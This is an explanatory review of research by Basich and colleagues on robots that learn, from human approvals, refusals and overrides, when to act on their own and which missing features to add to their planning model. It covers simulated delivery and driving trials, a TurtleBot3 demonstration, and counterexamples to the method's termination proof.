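Redundancy matters when a robot can sense the same thing in different ways. In the 2021 simulation, a door's handle indicated whether the robot could push the door open. If the log contained both "has a handle" and "push or pull", each would have a relevance of 0.99. A ranking by relevance alone would put both at the top, and the robot would train two new profiles that make the same predictions. Under mRMR, once the robot selects one, the other scores zero, so a feature with new information can rank above it.

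Mutual information also removes the disadvantage of features with several values. In the example with 30 doors, the door's size removes all uncertainty about the answer, so it gets the highest possible score even though two of its three values predict the same signal. In 2022, Basich and colleagues used a variant called FCQ, which divides relevance by redundancy instead of subtracting redundancy from relevance. It measures relevance with the F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and redundancy with correlation.

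Neither version solves the problem that limited Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm, which is that some features matter only in combination. If the side of a door and the day of the week predicted the answers only when taken together, the robot would rank both at the bottom. To find such a pair, it would have to score every pair, and ten inactive features make 45 pairs. Basich and colleagues also mention JMI, an alternative to mRMR that scores a feature together with those already selected. JMI would give the day a high score once the robot had selected the side, but the robot would have no reason to select the side first.

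### Testing the new feedback profile

A feature can rank highly by chance, especially when the robot has few answers and many candidate features. The robot therefore trains a new feedback profile for each candidate and tests it on the quarter of the data it held back.

In both versions, λ is a GA²M, a statistical model that adds up one learned curve for each feature and one learned surface for each pair of features. Basich and colleagues chose it because it works well with few features when pairs interact, and in 2020 they added that people can easily interpret it. This kind of model could learn the rule that connects the side of the door and the day of the week if both were candidates in one set, but the ranking that comes before it is the weak point.

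The July 2020 version requires the new profile to perform at least α better than the current one, but the paper does not give the value of α used in the simulations. In 2021, Basich and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two possible answers, it is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)),

where

- a is the number of approvals that the profile predicted correctly;
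- b is the number of refusals that it predicted as approvals;
- c is the number of approvals that it predicted as refusals;
- d is the number of refusals that it predicted correctly.

A value of 1 means every prediction was right, 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing, and −1 means every prediction was wrong. A generalised formula covers more than two signals.

The Matthews coefficient has an advantage over accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. If a robot meets 19 push doors for every pull door, a profile that always predicts approval is right 95% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 because it does not distinguish push doors from pull doors.

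A new feature has to meet two conditions in the 2021 version. The coefficient of the new profile must be above 0.5, and it must be at least 0.05 higher than that of the current profile. In the illustration, the current profile predicts approval at every closed door and has a coefficient of 0. The opening direction gives a coefficient of 1 and passes easily. A profile that uses colour predicts approval for red doors and refusal for blue ones, so its coefficient is

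(8 × 6 − 3 × 3) / √(11 × 11 × 9 × 9) = 39/99 ≈ 0.39.

Colour would fail the first condition even if the robot had no sensor for the opening direction and colour were the only candidate. (The figure is the same as the Pearson correlation because the two measures coincide when there are only two colours and two answers.)

These calculations use all 20 answers, but a robot with no other data would have only five in its validation set, which makes the test unreliable. If those five were chosen at random, a profile trained on the other 15 would score above 0.5 with colour alone at least 40% of the time. So a robot that could not sense the opening direction would have a considerable chance of adding colour to its model.

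A large dataset causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robot also has 380 answers from other situations involving doors, 200 approvals and 180 refusals, and already predicts all of them correctly. Its only errors are the 9 refusals at closed doors, and its Matthews coefficient over all 400 answers is 0.956. Adding the opening direction would raise this to 1, but the improvement of 0.044 is less than the required 0.05, so the robot would reject a feature that explains the indiscriminate state perfectly. Basich and colleagues kept their requirements modest because stricter ones could exclude features that matter in only a small part of the state space, or even in a single state.

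In the 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues changed the conditions again and also replaced the GA²M with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The new coefficient had to be above 0 and at least 0.2 higher than the current one. Colour, with an improvement of 0.39, would pass this test if it were the only candidate. But the larger margin makes it harder to add features that rarely matter. If approvals and refusals are equally common and the robot errs only by predicting approval when the human refuses, even a perfect feature can't improve the coefficient by 0.2 unless at least 11% of the robot's predictions are wrong.

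### Updating the model

Once a feature has passed, the robot makes it active and splits its states accordingly, so "closed door" becomes "closed push door" and "closed pull door". The robot then uses the stored data to re-estimate the feedback profile, λ, and the human transition function, τ, which predicts where the robot will end up if the person takes control. It leaves the costs and its own transition function, T, unchanged.

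Basich and colleagues explain most clearly why this is sufficient in their 2022 article. They assume that T is already accurate wherever the robot may act on its own, so the new feature affects only what the person does, which λ and τ describe. The robot learned λ and τ from recorded interactions, so it can recalculate them for the new states without collecting more data.

T may well be wrong in places where the robot is not allowed to act. For example, the robot's model may predict that pushing any closed door opens it, which is false for pull doors. But at l1 the planner multiplies that prediction by the probability of approval. After the split, this probability is 0 at pull doors, because the person refused all 9 requests there. The incorrect prediction therefore doesn't affect the plan, even though the robot still doesn't know that pushing a pull door is useless.

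The new estimates change the plan immediately. Suppose the costs are the same as before and only l0 and l1 are permitted at closed doors. Before the split, getting through any closed door by asking had an expected cost of about 7.9. After the split, the planner asks only at push doors, at a cost of 3, and hands over control at pull doors, at a cost of 11. The person may now also agree to let the robot open push doors without supervision.

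The method requires the robot's transition function to be accurate enough in every situation where the robot may act autonomously. Basich and colleagues justify this assumption by explaining that they intend the method for a robot that was built well for the situations its designers foresaw but will also meet ones they didn't. They do not intend it to repair a robot whose basic model is poor.

The person must also understand the robot well enough to keep it from attempting things it cannot do, and give consistent feedback. Basich and colleagues consider this reasonable because an organisation can train people before deploying a robot, or give them standard criteria for their answers. They add that recognising and recovering from failures is a separate field of research.

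The person's understanding matters because the method looks for conflict only in the feedback. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the robot can open pull doors and approves all 20 requests. The robot would fail to open 9 of the doors by pushing, but the answers in its log would all agree. It would predict approval with confidence, so "closed door" would not be indiscriminate and the robot would never search for a missing feature. U-Tree could have split the state in this case because it compares the rewards that follow an action. In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues suggest that the method can still help to identify missing features if either assumption fails, but that someone would then have to correct the transition and cost functions directly, for instance through a software update.

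A person who is unsure what the robot can do has no good way to say so, because they can only answer a request with yes or no. If they guess, their guesses look the same in the log as answers that depend on a missing feature. In both 2020 and 2021, Basich and colleagues wrote that they were investigating additional signals that would let a person indicate a lack of knowledge or confidence, so that the robot would gather more information before acting.

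## Delivery trials in simulation and on a small robot

In July 2020, Basich and colleagues tested the first version of their method on a simulated campus, where a robot delivered packages to rooms in different buildings. In 2021, they tested the revised version on a similar simulated campus and on a small physical robot. Each simulation compared a robot that could add features to its planning model with one that could use only the features it started with.

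### The campus and its decoys

The robot needed a person for only two kinds of obstacle, doors and crosswalks. Traffic at each crosswalk changed at random, but visibility was fixed, for example by a blind corner. The simulated person considered some features of the campus and ignored others.

| Feature | Robot's planner at the start | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at a crosswalk | Used it | Considered it |
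| Door open or closed | Used it | Considered it |
| Visibility at a crosswalk | Ignored it | Considered it |
| Door size (light, medium or heavy) | Ignored it | Considered it |
| Door opens by pushing or pulling | Ignored it | Considered it |
| Time of day (2021 only) | Ignored it | Considered pedestrian traffic, which varied with it |
| Door colour | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| One-way or two-way street | Ignored it | Ignored it |

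The last two features were decoys. In one building, door colour always matched door size. Street type matched visibility at every crosswalk but one. A program played the person, following a fixed rule but sending a random signal 5% of the time.

To see how a robot can reject a decoy, suppose the person refuses heavy doors and approves light ones. In one building, all ten heavy doors are red and all ten light doors are blue. A second building also has ten heavy and ten light doors, but half of each kind are red. If the robot gets one answer at each of the 40 doors, weight predicts all 40 answers and colour predicts only 30. A robot that worked only in the first building could not tell which feature mattered. Visibility and street type were even harder to separate, because only the answers at one exceptional crosswalk could distinguish them.

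### Deliveries between random rooms

In one of the July 2020 experiments, the robot had a new starting point and destination in every episode. The robot that could add features reached nearly 100% level-optimality, both over all states and over the states it had visited. The robot with fixed features gained only a few percentage points over all states. Level-optimality rose after each addition and then plateaued until the next, which also suggests that the new features caused the improvements. Basich and colleagues report that the robot added only features that the person used.

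The 2021 simulation ran for 200 episodes, again with random starting points and destinations. The robot found all four features it lacked: door size, opening direction, visibility and time of day. It reached about 100% level-optimality over all states and more than 90% over the states it had visited. The fixed-feature robot's score over all states barely changed.

These are good results on an easy version of the problem. In July 2020, the robot's planner ignored three features of doors, two of which were correct choices to add, and two features of crosswalks, one of which was correct. Even a robot that chose at random would often have picked a useful feature. The simulation also supplied each feature as a category, such as "heavy", so the robot did not have to judge a door's weight from a camera image. Basich and colleagues called the results preliminary and described the features as few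 and "highly abstract".

The same researchers wrote both the person's rule and the robot's list of features, so the list was certain to contain the person's reasons or, for pedestrian traffic, a substitute. The simulations therefore test whether the method can pick the relevant features from a short list, but not how often a robot's list would contain a real person's reasons.

### One route and one crosswalk

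In the other July 2020 experiment, the robot made the same delivery in every episode and never added the missing crosswalk feature. Basich and colleagues explain that the robot used only one crosswalk, so the feedback it received did not vary enough.

Visibility at that crosswalk never changed, so it could not explain why answers differed. The answers may not even have looked inconsistent. If a person decides by traffic and visibility, and visibility is constant, traffic alone predicts every answer apart from random errors. The robot's model was adequate for the one crosswalk it used, so the robot had no reason to look for another feature.

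The gap would matter as soon as someone sent the robot elsewhere. If it had learned at a crosswalk with a clear view that the person approves crossing in light traffic, it would expect the same approval in light traffic at a blind corner. The person could refuse if the robot still had to ask, but not if it already had permission to cross unsupervised in light traffic at every crosswalk. In their March 2020 driving simulation, Basich and colleagues limited how far feedback and permissions carried over to other situations, because mistakes there would be dangerous.

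The March 2020 campus trial, in which the robot's features were fixed, had already shown the value of varied tasks. After 150 episodes, a robot with a single task reached about 90% level-optimality over all states, while a robot with random tasks reached about 95%. The second robot came close to 100% by episode 450. It needed about 375 feedback signals, some 100 more than the first robot needed to master its own route. The single-task robot learned little about places it never visited. The July experiment showed that a robot on a regular round may also never discover that its model lacks a feature.

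On the single task, the robot with fixed features stayed below 40% level-optimality over the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the robot that could add features.

The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a robot that remembers each door separately. On a single route, such a robot would need no new features, because a door's size and opening direction never change. The March 2020 robot may have worked in a similar way. It reached almost 100% level-optimality over the states on its route, although it did not model visibility and the meaning of door colours in that trial changed from building to building, so it probably tied the person's answers to particular places. The July robot's low score suggests that it pooled its records across doors instead.

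Knowing the relevant features lets a robot predict the answer at a door it has never seen. The near-perfect scores over all states are some evidence that the refining robot could do this on the simulated campus. Neither paper tested it on a second campus.

### Why the score depends on the states counted

In 2021, the robot with fixed features started at about 93% level-optimality over all states, before it had learned anything. Most of the campus was open ground, where the robot could act without supervision from the first episode, which was already the right level. It had something to learn only in the few states with obstacles, so even a robot that learned everything could gain only about 7 percentage points.

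A delivery route has a much larger share of obstacles than the campus as a whole, since every trip between buildings leads through doors. In the first episode of the March 2020 single-task trial, the robot took only 41.7% of its actions without supervision. A robot that chose the right level on open ground and the wrong one at every obstacle would be right for about 42% of the actions on such a route, although it might still score 93% over the whole campus.

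The score over visited states is therefore a better measure of the robot's everyday work. In their 2022 article on driving simulations, Basich and colleagues also call the results for visited states "more important". The 2021 scores of about 100% over all states and just over 90% over visited states are compatible if the visited states were a small part of the campus. For example, a robot that visited 100 of 1,000 states, used the wrong level in eight of them and was right everywhere else would score 92% over visited states and 99.2% over all states.

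Both scores must use the distinctions the person makes, or a robot that confuses push doors with pull doors could still score well. Even the score over visited states counts each state once, however often the robot goes there, so a mistake at the main entrance has the same weight as one at a storeroom the robot entered once.

### Requests and costs

The number of feedback signals measures more directly how often the robot involved the person. In 2021, the total for the robot that could add features had begun to level off by episode 200, while the total for the robot with fixed features kept growing at a constant rate. On the single task in July 2020, the robot with fixed features had received over 100 more signals than the other robot by episode 200.

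But signal counts can understate the person's work. In the March 2020 model, Basich and colleagues assume that signals occur only at l1 and l2, so a person who does all the work of opening a door for the robot at l0 adds nothing to the count.

The simulated person also never got tired. Basich and colleagues noted in 2022 that people may become fatigued after taking control repeatedly, or frustrated when a robot keeps switching between levels. Fatigue could affect people's answers as well as the burden of giving them. The simulated person's errors were random, but a tired person might make most of their errors at the end of a shift. Those errors would correlate with the time of day, and the robot could wrongly infer that the time was one of the person's reasons.

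The researchers also compared each robot's predicted delivery costs with the actual costs. In both years, the prediction error fell almost to zero for the robot that could add features but stayed large for the robot with fixed features. In July 2020, the fixed-feature robot's deliveries cost much more than it predicted, especially on the single task.

The costs from the earlier door example show how such an underestimate can arise. A robot that cannot distinguish push doors from pull doors expects a cost of 9 per closed door if it asks. The actual cost is 3 at a push door. At a pull door, each refused request costs 6 and handing over control costs 11, so the total is 29 if the robot hands over control after three refusals. The average over both types is then 16 instead of 9.

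Accurate cost predictions help the planner choose routes, but they don't mean that the robot's costs are low. A robot that handed over control at every obstacle could predict its costs very well and still burden the person. In their July 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues also claim a lower cost of operation, but their cost plots compare each robot with its own predictions, not with the other robot.

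### The TurtleBot3 run

In 2021, Basich and colleagues also ran the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot for research and teaching. The robot had to travel from the top left corner of a test area to the bottom left. The person would let it open the push doors on the way but not the pull doors.

The robot's route changed twice:

1. At first, the robot did not distinguish between types of door. It took the shortest path, which led to a pull door near the bottom, and had to ask a person to open it.
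2. After adding a feature called "doortype", it avoided that door and went through a push door instead. It then tried the nearest door on its new route, which was another pull door. The person refused, and the robot asked for help.
3. On its final route, it used only push doors, although this path was longer than the other two.

The second route shows that a robot can add the right feature and still not know how to use it. According to Basich and colleagues, the robot was not yet confident that door type explained the earlier refusals. The person might have objected only to that particular door. A refusal at a second pull door made door type a more likely explanation. The robot needed experience with more than one pull door, just as the robot on the simulated campus would have needed experience with more than one crosswalk.

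The physical robot's run is a demonstration on a single task. Basich and colleagues describe the three routes but report no success rate or number of feedback signals for it, and they did not compare it with a robot that had fixed features. People had also defined and named the "doortype" feature beforehand, and it exactly matched the person's reason for refusing.

In July 2020, Basich and colleagues described a harder test, already under way, in which a real mobile robot would work directly with its raw sensor data. A neural network for images might replace the GA²M so that the robot could find discriminators in what it saw. The 2021 run used a physical robot, but the robot still chose from features that people had already named.

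## What the termination proof shows and where it fails

The delivery trials used a short list of features that was certain to contain the person's reasons or a substitute for them. A proof could go further, because it would cover any list and any person that met its conditions. Basich and colleagues published such a proof in three versions, as Proposition 1 in July 2020, Theorem 1 in 2021 and Proposition 4 in the 2022 article. In the introduction to the 2021 paper, Basich and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the method terminates, after which the robot adds no more features. The theorem itself is about indiscriminate states and has three main conditions:

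- the robot can sense or look up every feature the person uses (Fᴴ ⊆ F);
- the person is ε-consistent;
- the robot never stops receiving feedback on any action in any state.

If Iₜ is the number of indiscriminate states at time t, the conclusion is that there is some time t* for which

Iₜ = 0 for every t > t*.

The July 2020 version reaches this conclusion only in the limit, while the later versions claim a finite time. In 2021, Basich and colleagues also assumed that the robot's estimates converge. In 2022, they derived this convergence from the law of large numbers by treating each signal as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which requires one person whose habits do not change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, by Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, calls this person "a single static operator" and instead models operators whose state can change.

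### The two steps of the proof

Basich and colleagues first consider a robot whose active features already include everything the person uses. In each modelled state, each action then has one correct signal, which the person gives with probability at least ε. As answers accumulate, the robot's estimate of this probability approaches the true value. Because the threshold 1 − δ is below ε, the estimate eventually stays above the threshold.

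The published argument is slightly too loose. Basich and colleagues consider it enough for every estimate to be within δ of the truth, but the error has to be smaller than ε − (1 − δ). With ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.06, that is 0.01. If the true value is 0.95, an estimate of 0.90 is within 0.06 of it but still below the threshold of 0.94. This is easy to repair, because the estimates eventually get as close to the truth as necessary. Each robot will reach t* with probability 1, but t* differs between robots and can't be known in advance, because an unlucky run of mistakes is possible at any time.

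The second step concerns a robot that still lacks some of the person's features. If none of its states is indiscriminate, the proof is done. If one is, the person's answers there conflict more often than mistakes can explain, and Basich and colleagues conclude that some set of the missing features is a discriminator for that state. The robot adds the set, and the argument repeats. Because the list of features is finite, the robot must eventually run out of indiscriminate states or missing features. If it runs out of missing features, the first step applies.

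So the robot may stop while it still lacks features that matter to the person. The second step also assumes that the robot will find the right set of features and that this set will pass the validation test. In the July 2020 proof sketch, Basich and colleagues argue that the missing features will pass because their correlation with some signal will be near 1 and at least as high as that of any feature the person ignores.

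The theorem puts no limit on t*, so this could take any length of time. Diuk, Li and Leffler's result for the meteorologists, by contrast, gives roughly how many observations are enough. The number of answers the robot needs depends heavily on δ. By a rough calculation with ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.06, a state with no missing features needs about 1,900 answers per action before the chance that it still counts as indiscriminate falls to about 2%. With δ = 0.20, about a dozen answers are enough.

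The theorem doesn't rule out useless features either. A robot that activated its whole list on the first day would satisfy it, although its planner might then have too many states to handle. A robot that rejected every candidate would also stop adding features, so termination alone is a weak guarantee. Even the July 2020 sketch allows a tie between a feature the person uses and one they ignore, such as door size and door colour in one building of the delivery trials, so the robot could choose the wrong one. The evidence that the method leaves out irrelevant features comes from the simulations.

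### Constructed case: two features that matter only together

Suppose the person who approves left-hand doors on weekdays and right-hand doors at weekends makes no mistakes, and the delivery robot has logged ten answers for each combination.

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand door | 10 approvals | 10 refusals |
| Right-hand door | 10 refusals | 10 approvals |

The robot received ten approvals and ten refusals at left-hand doors, and the same at right-hand doors. It also received ten of each on weekdays and ten of each on weekends. Door side and day type therefore each have a correlation of 0 with approval, so a robot that ranks features one at a time has no reason to choose either.

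The claim in the July 2020 sketch that missing features have a correlation near 1 is therefore false for each of these features. Scoring them as a pair would not have helped that version of the method, because Basich and colleagues built their scores from single-feature correlations, so the pair would also have scored 0.

Searching through larger and larger sets, as Basich and colleagues suggested in 2022, would solve this problem. Once the robot tried pairs, it would find the side and the day, which together predict every answer. The theorem still holds in this case if the robot tests every set instead of relying on mRMR, although the number of sets grows quickly with the length of the list.

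A log is rarely so evenly balanced, and an imbalance can help. If the robot works every day of the week, five-sevenths of its answers come from weekdays. Left-hand doors then bring approval 71% of the time and right-hand doors 29%, so the side correlates with approval at 0.43. A robot that added the side to its model would then find that the day explains all the remaining conflict.

The validation test determines whether the robot could add the side. If the log contained only these answers, a profile that used the side would have a Matthews coefficient of 0.43, up from 0. The 2021 rule requires a coefficient above 0.5, so the robot would reject the side and never find the day. The 2022 rule requires a positive coefficient and an improvement of at least 0.2, so the robot would accept the side and could then find the day.

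### Constructed case: a rare danger

Suppose 3% of closed doors open onto a staircase, and the person always refuses those doors and approves the rest. The robot can sense the staircase but does not use it in planning. After 1,000 answers, its log contains 970 approvals and 30 refusals.

With δ = 0.05, a state is not indiscriminate if the robot can predict a signal there with probability above 0.95. The robot predicts approval for "closed door" with probability 0.97, so it never looks for a missing feature. More answers will only make it more certain of the 97%. The theorem holds, because no state is indiscriminate, but the robot has not learned the one distinction that could prevent an accident.

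The next danger is that the robot gets permission to open closed doors alone. A real person who knew about the staircases could refuse permission for closed doors in general. But in the 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues replaced that decision with a numerical rule, which allowed unsupervised action when the estimated chance of an override was below 15% for route planning or below 5% for overtaking an obstacle. If the person took over only at staircases, the 3% chance of an override would meet both limits.

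Oddly, a less reliable person would make the danger easier to detect. If the person gave the wrong answer 4% of the time, the approval rate would fall to about 93%:

0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 ≈ 0.932.

That is below the threshold, so the robot would start a search. The robot misses a flawless person's refusals because δ allows for mistakes that the person doesn't make. A designer who knew that the person never erred could set δ to 0.02 and detect the staircases, but consistency gives only a lower limit on reliability, and few designers will know a person's exact reliability.

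The failure occurs entirely in the first stage of the method. If the robot had tested the staircase feature on these 1,000 answers, the Matthews coefficient would have risen from 0 to 1, and the feature would have passed either version of the validation test. A robot could therefore catch such cases by occasionally testing inactive features in states that seem well modelled, though this would take more computation and produce more chance matches. The threshold also depends only on how predictable the answers are, so a 3% refusal rate counts the same whether the person is preventing a scratched door or a fall down the stairs.

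### Constructed case: a feature that matters in only one place

Suppose the robot also uses a loading ramp, and the person approves using it when it is dry and refuses when it is wet. The ramp is wet half the time. The person makes no mistakes, and the robot can sense water but doesn't use that information in planning. Of 10,000 answers in the log, 100 concern the ramp. The other 9,900 are half approvals and half refusals, and the robot predicts all of them correctly.

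The ramp is indiscriminate, with 50 approvals and 50 refusals, and wetness explains every answer there. But the robot compares feedback profiles on all its data. If it always predicts approval at the ramp, it makes only 50 mistakes in 10,000 predictions, and its Matthews coefficient is 0.990. Adding wetness would raise the coefficient to 1, an improvement of 0.01. The robot would therefore reject the feature under both the 2021 rule, which requires an improvement of 0.05, and the 2022 rule.

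Collecting more feedback won't help, because about 1% of the answers will still come from the ramp. The ramp therefore stays indiscriminate forever, even though the person is consistent, the feature is available and the feedback never stops. This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. A discriminator must, by definition, improve the whole feedback profile by at least α, so a feature that perfectly explains one state may not be a discriminator. The second step of the proof also needs α to be small enough for every feature the person uses.

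Basich and colleagues chose a modest margin in 2021 because of such features, but it is too large here. Their use of a separate dataset for each action reduces the problem, because answers about doors can't then outweigh answers about ramps. But it would not help if the robot drove along a hundred dry corridors for every ramp and logged both under the same action.

A smaller α would admit wetness, but also more features that fit by chance. The robot could instead measure the improvement only on held-back answers from the indiscriminate state. At the ramp, the coefficient would rise from 0 to 1. But each test would use far fewer answers, so the robot would have to wait longer before it could trust the result.

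### Whether a new feature can spoil a good state

Basich and colleagues state in both 2021 and 2022 that adding a discriminator never makes a well-modelled state indiscriminate, which they call "trivially true". They argue that if the new feature doesn't affect the state, the state's feedback profile stays the same. If the feature does affect it, the robot splits the state, and the original can't become indiscriminate because it "by definition no longer exists".

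The second half of this argument depends entirely on wording, since what matters in practice is whether the new, smaller states are well modelled. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 answers in the staircase example came from the basement, where half the doors open onto a staircase, and that no other floor has such doors. The robot now makes the floor an active feature because it explains some other conflict. "Closed door" becomes two states:

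| State | Approvals | Refusals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door, before the split | 970 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Closed door, basement | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Closed door, other floors | 940 | 0 | 1.00 |

A well-modelled state has produced an indiscriminate one. This helps because the robot can now detect the conflict that the average concealed and look for a feature to explain it. Successfully adding a feature can therefore increase the number of indiscriminate states, so a designer can't measure progress by that number alone.

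A split can also do harm when there is little data. If the robot had one approval and one refusal in the basement, its estimate there would fall to about 0.5, even if the refusal was a mistake. The likelihood test would stop the robot from searching for another feature with so little data, but the planner would still use the new estimate and might avoid the basement or hand over control there.

The first half of the argument can also fail. It would hold if the robot kept a separate count of answers for each state, but the feedback profile in the experiments was a statistical model fitted to many states at once. Adding a feature and refitting can therefore change its predictions for any state.

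In July 2020, Basich and colleagues still required a check that a new feature left no well-modelled state indiscriminate. The check would have protected the plan from splits based on too little data. But in the staircase example, it might also have kept both the floor and the hidden danger out of the model.

### Starvation

The third condition of the theorem, that feedback never stops, is hard to meet because a successful CAS needs less and less of it. Basich and colleagues call a state and action "starved" if the robot doesn't sample them often enough. The robot may never reach the state, as on the fixed delivery route, where it found no missing feature for crosswalks. It can also visit a state every day but always act at a level that yields no useful signal.

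At l0 the person performs the action, so the robot doesn't learn whether they would have approved its own attempt. At l3 nobody has to watch, so the absence of an override is weak evidence that the action was acceptable. Corrective feedback comes mainly from l1 and l2, and the robot in the March 2020 single-task trial used neither by episode 150.

Driving simulations show that human feedback can stop whether a system learns well or badly. In March 2020, Basich and colleagues simulated a car that had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It learned to complete the whole manoeuvre without supervision, after which the person gave it no more feedback. Its level-optimality stopped rising at about 90% over all states, because it had visited the remaining tenth too rarely or not at all. Feedback also stopped for the fixed-feature car in their 2022 simulation, after it settled on l0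 in much of its state space.

The proof of level-optimality has a related difficulty. In the 2022 version, the robot stops exploring other levels once the expected value of another signal, meaning how much it would improve the choice of level, is close to zero everywhere. With 500 approvals and 500 refusals at "closed door", this value is tiny because one more answer would change almost nothing. But the calculation takes the current states as given, so it leaves out what the answer could reveal about a missing feature. Feedback continues if the lowest-cost level is then l1 or l2, but if it is l0 or l3, the robot loses the evidence it would need to discover that its states are too coarse.

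Starvation leaves the existing log intact, so a robot that already has 40 answers at push and pull doors can still find the opening direction after it has stopped asking. Starvation does the most harm if the robot settles early or if the deciding feature has hardly varied so far. The problem arises again when the robot adds a feature, because each new state needs feedback too. After the robot learns to hand over every pull door, it receives no more answers at pull doors, so it can't discover that the person would let it try some of them.

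A designer could keep some feedback coming by making the robot ask at random even where it is allowed to act alone. This adds few questions, but it works slowly for rare dangers. If the robot asked at one closed door in a hundred and 3% of doors opened onto a staircase, it would receive a refusal about once in every 3,300 doors. Between refusals, it would open about 100 staircase doors without asking.

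### Proxy features

The 2021 delivery simulation didn't meet the theorem's first condition, because the robot could not sense pedestrian traffic. It used the time of day as a proxy, which predicted the person's answers only because it was correlated with traffic, their real reason. The robot's near-perfect score over all states suggests that this correlation was strong.

This success shows that the first condition is stricter than necessary. The first step of the proof works whenever the available features predict one signal with a true probability above 1 − δ in every state, whether or not they are the features the person uses. But the robot can't check in advance whether its proxies are that good.

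Suppose pedestrian traffic is heavy on 90% of weekday mornings, and the person refuses every crossing in heavy traffic. Once the robot uses the time of day, it predicts refusal on weekday mornings with a probability of 0.9. This is a large improvement, but with δ = 0.06 the state is still indiscriminate. The robot will keep searching for a feature that its sensors cannot supply, and each search gives an irrelevant feature another chance to pass by luck. The algorithm has no step that lets the robot conclude that nothing on its list explains the answers and report this to someone.

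In July 2020, Basich and colleagues had already discussed people who give feedback for reasons the robot cannot sense. They thought adding correlated features could still be worthwhile, but warned that these may cause problems where the correlation fails. For example, a robot on the simulated campus that couldn't sense visibility would have benefited from using street type, but it would have misjudged the one crosswalk where street type didn't match visibility.

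The harm depends on the direction of the mistake. A robot that relies on the clock will expect a refusal at nine in the morning even during the university holidays, when the crossing is empty. It may unnecessarily take a detour or hand over control, which wastes time but endangers nobody. It will also expect approval at three in the afternoon on the day of a football match, when the crossing is crowded. If it still has to ask, the person can refuse, and the refusal is evidence that the person's answers depend on more than the time of day. If it already has permission to cross alone at that hour, it will drive into the crowd, and its log will not show that anything was wrong.

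## Different people, different missing features: the driving studies of 2022 to 2023

A feature that explains one person's interventions may be irrelevant to another's. Basich and colleagues found signs of this in 2022, when they analysed overrides by two safety drivers, who ride in experimental self-driving cars and take over when necessary. In the same article, they tested their refinement method on simulated drivers with different reasons for taking over. In 2023, Mahmud and colleagues studied teams of remote operators whose availability and abilities change while a robot is working.

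### Two safety drivers

The prototype car could drive under supervision or leave all the driving to the person. Any braking or accelerating by the driver during supervised driving counted as an override. For each driver, Basich and colleagues correlated three types of override with the 11 features in the car's planning model. They numbered the features and the types without naming them, so the figures can show that the drivers differed but not what either of them paid attention to. Here are four of the 33 comparisons:

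| Feature | Type of override | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.055 | −0.410 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| 11 | 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |

The two drivers' correlations were almost identical for feature 5 but had opposite signs for feature 3. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model suits everyone. They don't give the number of overrides, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If each driver made 50 overrides, the correlations for a feature that influenced neither driver would still differ by 0.4 or more in about one comparison in 20.

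Basich and colleagues also write that no feature has a correlation beyond ±0.4, and they take this as a sign that even experts can't list in advance everything that matters to every driver. In their table, the largest figure for driver 1 is −0.399, but driver 2 has two larger ones, −0.410 and −0.549. Driver 2's figures for features 7 and 8 are identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error unless the two features always coincided on that driver's trips. The larger figures don't weaken the conclusion much, since even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only 30% of the variation in that type of override.

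Weak correlations are poor evidence of a missing feature, though. Suppose a driver brakes during a right turn only if something blocks the view, a pedestrian is present and there is another vehicle. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, each correlates with braking at only 0.38, although together they determine whether the driver brakes. Basich and colleagues gave their simulated drivers this rule for right turns. A better test would be to train a feedback profile on all 11 features at once and check its predictions on held-back data, but they report no such test for the safety drivers.

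For each driver, there is one set of three weights that makes the weighted correlations add up to zero for every feature, as happens when each record carries exactly one of the three signals. If all three signals are types of override, as Basich and colleagues describe them, the records leave out the moments when the driver did not intervene. The correlations would then show how a driver intervened but not what made them intervene at all, which a CAS also has to predict.

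### A vehicle behind the car

Basich and colleagues give an example of a feature that can matter to a driver but not to a car. A car is stuck behind a parked truck and has to use the oncoming lane to get past, so it waits until the lane is clear. Another vehicle then pulls up behind it. This doesn't change the car's chance of passing safely, so a designer would have good reason to leave it out of the planning model. But the person in the car may feel pressure to get moving and take over, even though waiting was the safe choice.

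If the car's model doesn't account for the vehicle behind it, these overrides look random. The car may then hand over control whenever it needs to pass something, even on empty roads where the driver would not have overridden it.

Adding the feature solves the prediction problem, but the car still can't judge whether the driver was right to take over. In the simulations, Basich and colleagues designed the rules so that the correct level was l0 wherever the driver would override or refuse an action, and l3 everywhere else. A car that has learned to notice the vehicle behind it will therefore hand over control to an impatient driver, although it could have waited safely itself, and under these rules it counts as working at its competence.

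### The simulated roads and drivers

Basich and colleagues used two driving tasks. In the navigation task, a car travelled between random points on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Its planner used information about pedestrians, blocked views and other vehicles at intersections, and about the number of lanes and any obstruction on the road. In the passing task, the car repeatedly had to get around a stationary obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It could wait, edge out for a better view, or go. The passing task left out l1, the level at which the car asks for approval before acting, because asking before every split-second decision could be dangerous.

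The car could sense several features that its planner did not use at first. In both tasks, it could sense whether a vehicle was behind it, whether it had been waiting, the time of day (day or night), and the weather (sunny, rainy or snowy). In the navigation task, it could also sense vehicles to its left and right.

Three programs simulated the drivers. They shared basic safety rules, such as the one for right turns, and each also had its own habits.

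| Driver | When they took over in the navigation task | When they took over in the passing task |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Always in snow at night; at intersections in rain at night; for overtaking in snow, or in rain at night on a two-lane road | In snow, or in rain at night |
| Conscientious | With a vehicle behind, if the car was overtaking, waiting at an intersection or sharing the intersection with another vehicle | With a vehicle behind, if the car stopped, or if it had been waiting and only edged forward |
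| Rushed | Did not take part | If the car stopped, had been waiting, or had priority and did not go |

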